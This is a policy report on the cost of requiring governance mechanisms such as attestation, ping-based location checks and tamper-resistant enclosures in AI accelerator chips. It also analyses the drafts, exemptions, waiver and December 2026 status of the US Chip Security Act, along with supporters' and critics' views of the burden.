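# What it would cost to require governance mechanisms in every AI chip

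## What a mandate on every AI chip vendor would require

An AI accelerator is a chip built to run the arithmetic of AI models. Examples include graphics processors (GPUs) from NVIDIA and AMD, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and chips from a number of startups. Researchers and legislators have proposed that these chips carry governance mechanisms, functions that let an outside party verify or limit how someone uses the chip. A mechanism can be in the chip itself, its software or its firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and runs its hardware.

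The proposals grew largely out of US export controls. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that exporters and officials have no reliable way to learn who holds an AI chip once it has left the country. It proposes building the check into the hardware, as Apple does to block unauthorised apps on iPhones.

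The US Chip Security Act is the proposal nearest to becoming law. It would require location verification on exported advanced AI chips (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). A universal mandate would require a governance mechanism in every vendor's accelerators, wherever they are sold. The cost of either rule depends on what the chip must do and how much of the necessary circuitry it already contains.

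### From specification to sale

Most of the industry designs its own accelerators and pays contract manufacturers to make them. Work starts with a specification, which sets the chip's speed, memory and power draw. At this stage, architects must also plan for any governance mechanism that needs its own circuits. They have to reserve area for it, decide which signals on the chip it can observe, and settle who will hold its keys.

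Engineers then write the circuits in a hardware description language and use IP blocks, ready-made designs that the company licenses or reuses, for standard parts. The company can also license a security block, but someone still has to connect it to the reset logic, the memory and the firmware loader, which nobody has done before on a new architecture.

Verification runs alongside design, as engineers simulate the chip to find cases where it departs from the specification. For a security function, they must also look for sequences of events that nobody specified and that let an attacker in. Debug ports are one example of the difficulty, because engineers need them to diagnose the first samples, but an attacker can use an open port to get the chip's keys.

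Chip designers send the finished design to the factory at a stage called tape-out. Fixing a circuit error after that requires new masks (the patterned plates that print the circuit on silicon) and another pass through the factory, which takes months. Firmware can still be changed after tape-out, so the cost of a rule depends heavily on whether it requires changes to the circuits.

When the chips come back, the vendor tests each one, packages it with its memory and tests it again. A chip that signs messages needs a unique secret key, which adds a step on the test line. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the chip generate its own key, because a key supplied from elsewhere exists briefly outside the chip. After the sale, the vendor must keep publishing firmware fixes, maintaining the register of genuine chips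 and withdrawing trust from compromised ones.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that a location check could be added during fabrication if it needs a physical part, or as software before final sale. It considers neither route onerous, though it expects manufacturers to resist giving up space on the chip. That judgement applies to location checks on chips that already have security modules, such as those from NVIDIA and AMD. But O'Gara and colleagues estimate that mechanisms requiring significant changes to an accelerator's design could take several years to reach production.

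### Root of trust, secure boot and attestation

Most mechanisms depend on the root of trust, a small isolated block that holds keys and checks the firmware before the rest of the chip starts. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, has one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, describes it as relying on keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture.

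Those keys work in pairs. The private key, which never leaves the chip, produces digital signatures, and anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. The vendor signs its firmware with the private key from its own pair. When the chip powers on, the root of trust blocks any firmware that lacks the vendor's signature, a process called secure boot. It also records a measurement, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the firmware changes. NVIDIA has authenticated the firmware on its data-centre GPUs since the V100, several generations before the H100.

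Attestation is the signed statement by which a chip proves its identity and the firmware it is running. One exchange goes like this:

1. A server generates a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The root of trust puts the nonce together with its firmware measurements and signs the whole with the chip's private key.
3. The chip returns this report with a certificate, in which the vendor vouches that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
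4. The server traces the certificate back to the vendor and confirms that the vendor has not revoked it. It then checks the signature, the nonce and the measurements.

A developer describes nearly the same order for NVIDIA's hardware in a forum post, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. NVIDIA's reference page *GPU Claims* lists the nonce and the measurements among the items the checker reports on. The nonce stops an owner from replaying an old report, and the signature stops one machine from posing as another. Comparing the measurements with the vendor's published reference values reveals altered firmware.

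Someone has to run the server that appraises the attestation evidence from each chip. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for internet engineers, separates this role, the "Verifier", from the "Relying Party", which decides what to do about the evidence. NVIDIA operates a verifier for its own chips. Under a universal mandate, the relying party would presumably be a regulator or an exporter. Every other vendor would need its own certificates, reference values and verifier, or a supplier to provide them.

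*5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a chip that ties location to enforcement, points out that NVIDIA's attestation establishes a chip's firmware state but not its location.

### Timing a reply to bound a distance

Ping-based location verification also times the exchange. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Suppose a server at a known location, called a landmark, receives a correctly signed reply 10 milliseconds after sending the nonce. The signal can have covered at most 2,000 km out and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It may be much closer, because routers and the chip also add delay.

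IAPS illustrates the method with real network measurements from a landmark in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip can be at most 933 km away, which makes a location in China implausible. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which raises the limit to 4,848 km. That radius covers both Japan and much of China, so the measurement cannot rule out China, but it does not show that the chip is there.

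*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that a dishonest host can add delay but cannot cut it below the true travel time. A quick reply therefore proves that the host is nearby, but a slow one is inconclusive. A regulator has to treat slow replies as failures and investigate them, including those from honest owners with poor connections.

Signals can travel faster over a satellite radio or laser link than through fibre. A cautious verifier could allow for this by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the 1,000 km bound to 1,500 km. IAPS tested this stricter assumption against real ping times and concluded that it would often wrongly fail chips whose reported locations are true, perhaps in more than half of cases.

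The timing check locates whatever device holds the private key, so it also depends on the chip's hardware to keep that key from being copied. If an owner can copy the key out of a chip in Shanghai and load it into a machine in Tokyo, the machine in Tokyo answers and the check passes, even though the chip is still in Shanghai.

### Four levels of mechanism

Proposals differ in how far they reach into the hardware, and the differences sort into four levels.

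| Level | What the vendor provides | Example | Latest point of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Location or status reporting in software or firmware, with no new silicon | Timed replies from a chip that already holds a key | After sale, by update |
| 2 | A hardware root of trust that signs reports about the chip's identity and firmware | The H100's attestation report | Before tape-out |
| 3 | Usage limits or licences that the chip's own circuits enforce | A licence that runs out after a set amount of computation | Specification |
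| 4 | Level 2 or 3 functions with protection against an owner who has the chip in hand | An enclosure that erases the keys when someone opens it | Specification of chip and package, sometimes of the server |

Level 1 adds little cost where Level 2 already exists. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have prototyped a rudimentary ping check on the H100 and that NVIDIA is building its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell generation. They estimate that governments and companies could put the method in place in about a year. On a chip without a root of trust, the same software would have to keep its key in ordinary memory, where the owner could copy it. A vendor of such chips could technically comply with a Level 1 rule at little cost, but the check would give the regulator almost no assurance.

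At Level 3 the mechanism begins to involve the circuits that do the chip's main computation. O'Gara and colleagues break offline licensing into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a signed message that permits a certain amount of computation. It names one device and carries a serial number, so an owner cannot share it among chips or use it twice. The meter counts work, for instance in clock cycles, and the throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. In one version that Ansari describes, the chip drops to 1% of its performance.

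Intel already sells licences that unlock features on certain processors, so some of this has commercial precedent. Accelerators also have performance counters, but users can reset them, so a meter fit for licensing needs different circuits and memory that keeps its count when the power goes off. The chips also need more verification, because a fault in the throttle shuts down an honest customer's machine.

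The threat at Level 4 is an owner who can attack the chip in a laboratory. CNAS acknowledges that designers of commercial mechanisms do not usually plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Because such an attacker might extract the key, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a GPU be identified by its physical quirks instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, though only in small tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more elaborate design called FlexHEG, in which a separate processor monitors the accelerator from inside a tamper-proof enclosure that wipes its secrets if someone breaks in.

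Bank cards and similar small devices have long had protection of this kind, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that it may not transfer easily to AI chips. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts, and an enclosure must let that heat out without leaving an opening for tampering. The enclosure also makes repairs harder, and a false alarm rate that is negligible on one chip becomes a nuisance in a cluster of thousands.

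Cost should therefore rise with the level. Level 2 needs silicon and a key for every chip, Level 3 ties that silicon to the chip's main function, and Level 4 also involves the package, the cooling and the customer's maintenance staff. This order is consistent with Ansari's readiness ratings, which list software-based location checks as near-term, and hardware off-switches and tamper-resistant location checks as still needing research. The increases are uneven, though, because a vendor that already sells a root of trust to its cloud customers has paid for Level 2 and faces its next large expense at Level 3.

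### Three kinds of cost

The cost per chip covers the silicon area the mechanism occupies, any change to the package, and the extra seconds on the test line to install and check keys. The total grows in proportion to the number of chips a vendor sells, and the cost per chip is a larger share of the price of cheaper chips.

A vendor pays for engineering, verification and certification once per chip design, however many chips it sells. Certification means that an outside laboratory tests the security function. The cost of services that the vendor must run after sale also depends little on the number of chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware for a ping check would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The IAPS report they draw on put the whole scheme at less than $1 million over several years, so the estimates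 are unsettled. Even at $2.5 million a year, the network would cost $2.50 per chip annually for a vendor with a million chips in service and $500 for one with 5,000, unless vendors share one.

Delay is expensive because accelerators become outdated quickly. O'Gara and colleagues assume a lifetime of around three years, or a new generation every two. On a two-year cycle, a vendor that reaches the market six months late loses a quarter of its time before the next generation arrives, while still paying its engineers. The cost of delay from the same mechanism can be close to zero if the vendor learns of the rule at specification, or ruinous if it learns a month before tape-out.

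### What "universal" adds

Most existing proposals ask for less than a universal mandate. CNAS recommends exempting hardware from new export restrictions if its vendor installs defined security features. O'Gara and colleagues would monitor only the highest-risk hardware and exempt products such as gaming GPUs. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to a universal rule. It suggests that a group of allied states could require features such as location verification, networking limits and remote enforcement, using the leverage they have because all production of the latest chips takes place on their territory. This proposal still covers only state-of-the-art chips, so it would leave out many modest accelerators from small firms.

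One company's solution would not be enough for a mandate that covers every vendor. O'Gara and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all begun chip projects, and they caution against fitting a mechanism too closely to today's dominant designs. A regulator would have to write a requirement that very different architectures can meet, then check that each one does.

A mandate covering every country of sale could not rely on export licences, which both the Chip Security Act and the CNAS inducement depend on. A chip sold in the vendor's home country needs no export licence, and a promise of easier exports does nothing for a firm that does not export. Location reporting also loses much of its purpose for domestic sales, because smuggling does not arise in the same form. At Level 3, the harder question is who issues the licences. Ansari considers the main objection to remote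 disablement political, since many states would refuse to let a foreign authority have that power over their computers.

Chips that have no root of trust today would need the most additional work. CNAS finds many of the needed features in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA, and firms in that position could meet a Level 1 rule mostly through firmware. A vendor without those features would have to return to the specification stage and pay all three kinds of cost at once. Chips already in customers' hands cannot be redesigned. For hardware that exposes no attestation path, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* offers a partial substitute that combines a physical fingerprint with timing, but its guarantees are weaker than those a vendor's key provides.

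A root of trust is not necessarily enough either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against firmware roll-back, which should stop an owner from reinstalling an old, properly signed version with a known flaw, is probably too weak, so verification might need new chips. It also allows two to four years for ping-based tracking, while Avellar and Grunewald allow about one. Part of that gap is probably because they assume different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald count a check as useful if it makes smuggling more expensive, whereas an agreement between rival states has to hold up against a government that wants to cheat.

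## What the Chip Security Act requires and exempts

The Chip Security Act targets smugglers, so it can accept checks that a hostile government might defeat. Congress had not released the final wording by 4 December 2026. The best guide to it is an amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered on 28 June 2026. By then the bill had a slower timeline and was much more flexible than the version introduced in the Senate in May 2025.

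### From 180 days to one year

The *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025, would have given the Department of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Licence holders would have had to report promptly any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it.

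The bill also required Commerce to assess, within a year, mechanisms that go beyond location, including ways to verify a chip's workload and to change how illicitly acquired chips function. Those mechanisms would belong roughly to Levels 2 and 3. Commerce then had two years to require any it judged appropriate. The bill contained no waiver.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares its clauses with those of the 2025 bill. She is a blogger with no legal background, but the passages she quotes closely match the June amendment. She assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga acknowledges in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman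 Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill drew on "industry feedback" and technical help from the administration, but he does not say which changes resulted.

The June text is the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Huizenga submitted it to the House Rules Committee, which decides what amendments reach a vote. The three versions compare as follows.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
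|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What Commerce must require | Location verification | One of several security mechanisms | One of several, in line with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report diversion or tampering | Final rule must require reports of failed checks | Final rule may require reports of failed checks |
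| First assessment of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Requiring those mechanisms | Commerce must, within two years of the assessment, if it finds any appropriate | Commerce may, within two years | Commerce may, within two years |

The March committee text required Commerce to secure exported chips "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires this only to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself sends to Congress, so if the department recommends modest measures, its legal duty will also be modest.

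All three versions limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. This limit matters more to vendors than the deadline because it effectively rules out new circuits. The requirement therefore has to rely on what chips and their firmware can already do, or on measures that don't change the chip.

If the president signs the June text in late December 2026, Commerce would owe Congress its recommendations after 210 days, around July 2027, and a proposed regulation after 270 days, in September. The final rule would be due that December, about three months after vendors see the draft. The first assessment of enhancements would be due by December 2028, and Commerce would have until December 2030 to require them. It would have to repeat the assessment annually for three more years, so a requirement based on the last one could come as late as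 December 2033. Commerce could act before any of these deadlines.

### Four ways to satisfy the rule

The U.S. House amendment defines a chip security mechanism as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure. It names these as acceptable:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the customer's approved destination;
- periodic attestations, in which a company confirms that none of the chips is missing;
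- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of them, that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce designates.

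"Attestation" here means a company's statement about its stock, not the signed report that a chip produces about itself. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, be a subsidiary of such a firm, or be an entity that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce must also be satisfied that the US firm or its subsidiaries keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A reseller would find these conditions much harder to meet than an American cloud company running its own data centre abroad, because a reseller gives up control of the hardware when it sells it.

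Audits and company attestations require nothing in the chip, its firmware or its software, so an exporter that relied on them would comply without installing a governance mechanism. The cost would come from inspectors' time and record-keeping, and would depend more on the number of sites and customers than on the number of chip designs.

But Commerce, not the vendor, decides which mechanisms to accept, and it may vary them by region and company according to the risk of diversion. It could accept attestations from a large American operator for a site in Europe but require ping checks for a distributor in Southeast Asia. A vendor with both kinds of customer would still need the firmware. Commerce might also find audits alone too weak because, as Rehman argues, owners who expect an inspection can move incriminating hardware beforehand.

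### Limits on the burden

Most of the protections for industry are in a list that begins "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to". Under this wording, the law does not direct the Secretary of Commerce to do any of the following:

- require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside an approved area), or one that meaningfully weakens its cybersecurity;
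- mandate a location check that requires physical changes to hardware;
- apply the rules to a company that manufactures chips but does not design them;
- cover products that vendors neither design nor market for AI data centres;
- apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

"Does not direct" is weaker than "forbids". The June wording would not order Commerce to require kill switches, but Commerce could still require them if it had the authority elsewhere. It has considerable authority through export licensing, because advanced chips already need a licence to many destinations, with no presumption of approval, and the department can attach conditions. The same list also leaves its other enforcement powers intact. The clause on enhancements lets Commerce require any "enhanced" mechanism it considers appropriate, including those that need new circuits, though it must give priority to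 reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks.

The protection for hardware is also limited to location verification. A sensor that detects someone opening the package is a physical change to the chip but not a location check, so the clause on hardware changes would not apply to it.

Some exclusions are firmer because they are part of the definitions or the requirement itself. Commerce's powers under the amendment extend only to a "covered integrated circuit product", meaning an item in certain categories of the US export control list (chiefly high-performance chips and the computers that contain them) or a functional equivalent. The definition excludes products that vendors do not design or market for data centres, central processing units that are not similar to GPUs, and network chips that mainly route traffic. Commerce must keep revising the definition so that it covers only data-centre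 products.

The Act also does not cover chips that stay in the United States. Its duty applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country, so a sale from a vendor in California to a data centre in Texas does not trigger it.

The exemption for contract manufacturers is limited. They would not have to add mechanisms to chips that other companies designed, but a company that both designs and manufactures chips, as Intel does, would be responsible for its own products. Commerce may also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and may demand information for that record from anyone involved in the chip's design, manufacture, sale or distribution. A factory in Taiwan could therefore have to report information even though it has no mechanism to install.

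### The waiver

Commerce may waive any requirement in the June text, but only after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. It must also find that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with US national security interests, and that its existing export control powers have failed to deal with the problems that arise when enough rival foreign chips are on the market outside the rules.

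The test depends on competition from foreign chips, so high compliance costs alone would not meet it, even if they were ruinous for a particular company. The text sets out no procedure for a single vendor to apply. Commerce must also notify Congress at least 30 days before granting a waiver and provide a detailed quantitative analysis. The waiver would be most useful if, for example, many buyers in the Gulf began choosing Chinese accelerators to avoid the American checks. Commerce must assess the competitiveness of foreign chips every year, which would give it some of the evidence for a waiver.

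### What the official cost figures cover

The 210-day report should contain the first official analysis of what the mechanisms would cost industry. Commerce must study the costs and recommend mechanisms that are effective at detecting smuggling, technically feasible and cost-effective. The first rule must be consistent with those recommendations, so a mechanism that Commerce finds too expensive could be left out. The report must also include any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips that carry the mechanisms, which is similar to the incentive CNAS proposed.

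The June text does not list which costs the initial study must count, but it requires the assessment due after two years to examine effects on chip performance, the risk of introducing new vulnerabilities, and the expense of defeating each method at scale. The text does not require Commerce to separate a company's fixed costs from its costs per chip, or to report results for small vendors.

In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an estimate of the committee text dated 1 May, the Congressional Budget Office expects Commerce to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It also finds that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act. The estimate does not cover the cost of requiring governance mechanisms in every AI chip.

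That second figure leaves out nearly everything a chip vendor would spend, including the cost of writing the firmware, running landmark servers and sending auditors abroad. Under the 1995 act, conditions on an export licence do not count as mandates, because no exporter is entitled to a licence. The Congressional Budget Office therefore considered only companies that need no licence but would have to answer Commerce's requests for information. The office expects them to have that information readily available. A universal mandate would also apply to domestic sales, which need no export licence, so the office would presumably have to count the cost of complying for those sales.

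### Status in December 2026

Lawmakers chose to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that revised versions of several chip bills circulated in November, amid a controversy over Nvidia's links to a customer suspected of diverting chips to China. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions.

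Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He gave it on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, describes this as his first signal of support. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures in the defense bill. People familiar with the talks told her that the chip bills had undergone "minimal changes" and that the package could appear within days.

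Both chambers still have to pass the defence act, and the president has to sign it. Eastland notes that Nvidia, with White House backing, got another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the previous year's package. Such lobbying usually happens while negotiators reconcile the House and Senate versions, and the Chip Security Act was still in the package after that stage.

It is less certain that every clause of the June text survived. Eastland's sources called the changes minimal but did not specify which draft they were comparing against, and the November revisions came after Huizenga's amendment. Her summary of the bill, a requirement for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", fits the June definition, since audits and company attestations are ways of monitoring inventory. It does not show whether the deadlines, the waiver or the limits on hardware changes are the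 same.

### Levels and vendors the Act reaches

If the June wording holds, the first rule reaches Level 1 at most, through ping checks. The Act falls below Level 1 where Commerce accepts audits or attestations instead of ping checks. Nvidia announced shortly before Scott's decision that it would require some overseas cloud customers to run its own location-tracking software.

Commerce could later decide that a hardware root of trust (Level 2) is an appropriate enhancement and require it on exported chips, probably not before 2029 if it waits for the two-year assessment. To require Level 3, Commerce would have to go beyond what Congress directed, and the June amendment dropped the 2025 bill's explicit instruction to study workload verification and changes to a chip's functionality. For Level 4, Commerce would have to examine methods of preventing tampering but would not have to adopt any.

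The requirements apply to vendors that design data-centre accelerators powerful enough to fall under the US export control list and whose chips go abroad. NVIDIA and AMD clearly qualify. Google and Amazon presumably do too when they install their own chips in foreign data centres, although the attestation route seems well suited to them. The amendment makes no exception for small companies, so it also covers a startup that exports a sufficiently powerful accelerator. It does not cover a startup that sells only to American customers, a maker of chips for cars or gaming PCs, or a Chinese vendor whose products fall outside US export controls. A universal mandate would cover the American startup's domestic sales and the Chinese vendor's accelerators, and neither company could satisfy it with an audit.

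## Three views of the burden

Almost all public argument about cost concerns the Chip Security Act rather than a universal mandate. The Act's supporters say the burden would be small because the chips it covers already contain what a location check needs. Chip industry trade associations say it would be expensive and would not catch smugglers. Engineers and researchers who have assessed the mechanisms individually find some of them cheap and others years from working. Most of these people had large American vendors in mind, so their arguments apply only partly to a universal mandate.

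### The burden is small

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, is a former particle physicist who has designed chips. In May 2025 he said that the technology for tracking chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Two people familiar with Google's operations also told Reuters that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips for security.

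The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's point-by-point reply to industry objections, makes the fullest version of this case. It notes that data-centre GPUs already support attestation, which Nvidia markets to cloud customers, and that operators already collect each chip's temperature and power draw. It argues that a vendor could therefore add a timing check with a software update, and that the check would run separately from the customer's computation, as temperature monitoring does.

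Supporters also cite Nvidia's words and conduct. The Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that they could do what the Act requires, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

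Supporters can point to the IAPS cost estimate of less than $1 million over several years. Higher estimates assume 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the H100 demonstration used servers from an ordinary Google cloud service, so vendors might be able to rent much of the network. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that pings were the cheapest of the Act's options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review.

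These supporters think a cheap check is enough because they expect little of it. Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that signal timing would give only a country-level location. But he said the export control bureau at the Department of Commerce currently has no idea which chips to investigate once they are overseas. A rough check would separate chips that very probably have not been smuggled from those that deserve a closer look. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* adds that anyone smuggling chips for a large data centre would have to fake the locations of many thousands of them.

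The Action Fund claims a finer accuracy of about 50 miles. A signal travels that distance and back through fibre in under a millisecond, so the landmark would have to be in or near the chip's city. IAPS calculated a limit more than ten times as large for a chip in Tokyo, using a landmark in Osaka.

Supporters also expect the check to bring in enough sales to cover its cost. The Action Fund estimates that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024. It argues that without verification, Commerce has to either block exports to risky regions or tolerate the smuggling, and that tracking would let the department approve more sales to trusted partners. The June amendment does not guarantee vendors those additional approvals.

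Companies that sell location technology make a similar case. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a joint paper from the nonprofit American Security Fund (ASF) and the location-analytics company GeoComply, compares the Act with financial sanctions. The US Treasury recommends that online financial services use geolocation data to avoid serving people in sanctioned places, and US authorities have fined firms billions of dollars for compliance failures. The paper argues that if banks can check where their customers are, chip exporters can do the same for their chips.

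The comparison is loose because banks can often locate a customer's phone by satellite. The paper accepts that AI chips need the timing method instead and that network delays make it less precise. It says a well-designed system would overcome these problems but does not give a cost.

In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) adds that the bill largely lets companies choose the method and that Nvidia already offers an opt-in service. In her view, all that is missing is a requirement to use it.

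The sponsors want their bill to pass, the Action Fund campaigns for it, and GeoComply could win customers if it becomes law, so none of them is neutral. Their technical claim is still fairly easy to check, because it depends on a working demonstration and on features that Nvidia itself advertises. But the claim is about chips like the H100, so it does not extend to accelerators without a protected key.

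### The burden is heavy and falls on the wrong firms

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) is the main US trade body for chip companies, and Nvidia is a member. In March 2026 its president, John Neuffer, said that it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". His full statement, in DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*, adds that rushing to legislate "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips. He gives no figure for the cost. "Blanket mandates" fits the Senate bill of May 2025 better than the text that the House committee approved in March 2026, which let Commerce accept audits instead of on-chip checks.

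Transformer reports that the SIA and other trade groups had already written to the committee in July 2025 to ask for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. According to the Action Fund, they also argued that nobody had validated the technology "at a global deployment scale" and that many data centres have no outside connection that would let a chip answer a ping. The Action Fund replies that the first objection is circular, because the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as evidence against it. It says operators of isolated sites could use audits or company attestations instead.

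Other critics point to the continuing work that a requirement would create. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sets out the arguments on both sides. It reports the same low estimates for firmware and servers that supporters use, then adds export-specific compliance, audits, incident response planning, and coordination between lawyers, engineers and sales staff, none of which has an obvious commercial benefit.

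CSIS also points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that fails to answer a check may simply be off. If 5% of a fleet of 100,000 chips were off when a check was due, the vendor would have 5,000 missing replies to explain. Explaining them could cost more than the software, and the published estimates for firmware and servers do not include this cost.

Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the mechanism would itself be a security weakness. Vendors sell the same chips to American and allied customers, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location check could learn where governments and infrastructure operators keep their hardware. If the mechanism could also disable a chip, an attacker might use it to shut down systems that depend on the chip. Older chips could keep the flaw for years, and security teams already struggle to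 maintain products that vendors no longer support. He also expects the mechanisms to need extra components and power, and warns that even a slight loss of performance matters at the scale of AI training.

O'Grady was writing about the original Senate bill, which ordered a study of such features. The Action Fund responds that the law "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes, like the June wording, only specifies that they are not required.

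Joseph Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the burden of location tracking would fall on responsible American companies. They would have to install unproven tracking systems, work out unclear rules and report false alarms, while smugglers continued to use shell companies, resellers and complicated financing. Even an accurate location might reveal little, because a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. Hoefer would rather have the government vet customers and supervise resellers more closely.

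He argues partly against GPS components and real-time beacons, which ping checks do not need. His point about intermediaries is stronger, since a chip in an approved country can still work for a forbidden user. According to Infobae, Nvidia made a related argument in October 2026, telling MIT Technology Review that the smuggling found by authorities and journalists was negligible compared with the computing capacity China already has.

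The largest cost that critics describe is lost sales. CSIS says chipmakers' main concern is strategic risk, not the technical cost of implementation. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that any existed, but the episode showed how a foreign government can use the mere suspicion of tracking against a vendor. CSIS expects some buyers in Asia, the Middle East and Europe to look for suppliers that seem more neutral.

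Critics who take this position do not necessarily object to location checks themselves. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, which appeared just before the House committee's vote, accepts that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but objects to a government mandate because it would suggest growing US control over American AI technology. By this reasoning, Nvidia could impose Fleet Intelligence on some of its customers and still oppose a law requiring the same thing.

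Isaacs (2025), the SIA's vice-president for government affairs, told the Senate Finance Committee that the association represents 99% of the US semiconductor industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms. The SIA therefore speaks for companies that would pay to comply. The Action Fund adds a harsher explanation, that vendors profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up.

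A universal mandate would weaken the objection about lost sales, because buyers could not avoid the mechanism by changing supplier. But this would require countries such as China to enforce the rule on their own vendors. If they refused, American companies would bear the cost, and their competitors could advertise chips without the mechanism.

### The burden depends on the level

The two sides quote different development times, but both could be right, because one is for new circuits and the other is for software on a chip that already has a key. CSIS reports the critics' point that major changes to design and manufacturing take two to three years, while the Senate bill allowed 180 days. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that vendors could introduce location tracking in as little as six months. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer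 that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

Researchers who assess the mechanisms separately start from that difference. O'Gara and colleagues based their study on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. For each mechanism, they ask whether it is technically feasible, how an adversary might attack it and which research questions remain open. The mechanisms range from checks that developers have already prototyped to enclosures that nobody has shown to work on a large accelerator.

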